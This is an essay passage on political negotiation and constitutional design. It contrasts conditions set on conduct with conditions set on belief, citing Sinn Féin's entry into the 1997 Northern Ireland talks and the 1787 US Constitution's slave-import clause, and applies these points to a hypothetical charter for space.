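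Conditions for joining negotiations seem better when they concern conduct rather than belief. Sinn Féin, the party linked to the Irish Republican Army, joined the Northern Ireland peace talks in 1997 after the IRA renewed its ceasefire and the party committed itself to peaceful methods. It did not have to give up the aim of a united Ireland. But no fair procedure could satisfy someone whose central aim is to punish unbelievers forever, so the other delegates would have to be strong enough to refuse him.

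Whoever writes the limits will also have blind spots. A sociologist commenting on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argued that long-term danger often comes less from open zealotry than from ways of thinking that people come to treat as neutral. The United States Constitution of 1787 barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and barred amendments to that clause before that year. A charter for space could reduce the risk of a similar mistake by making protections easy to extend to new kinds of victims and very hard to remove.
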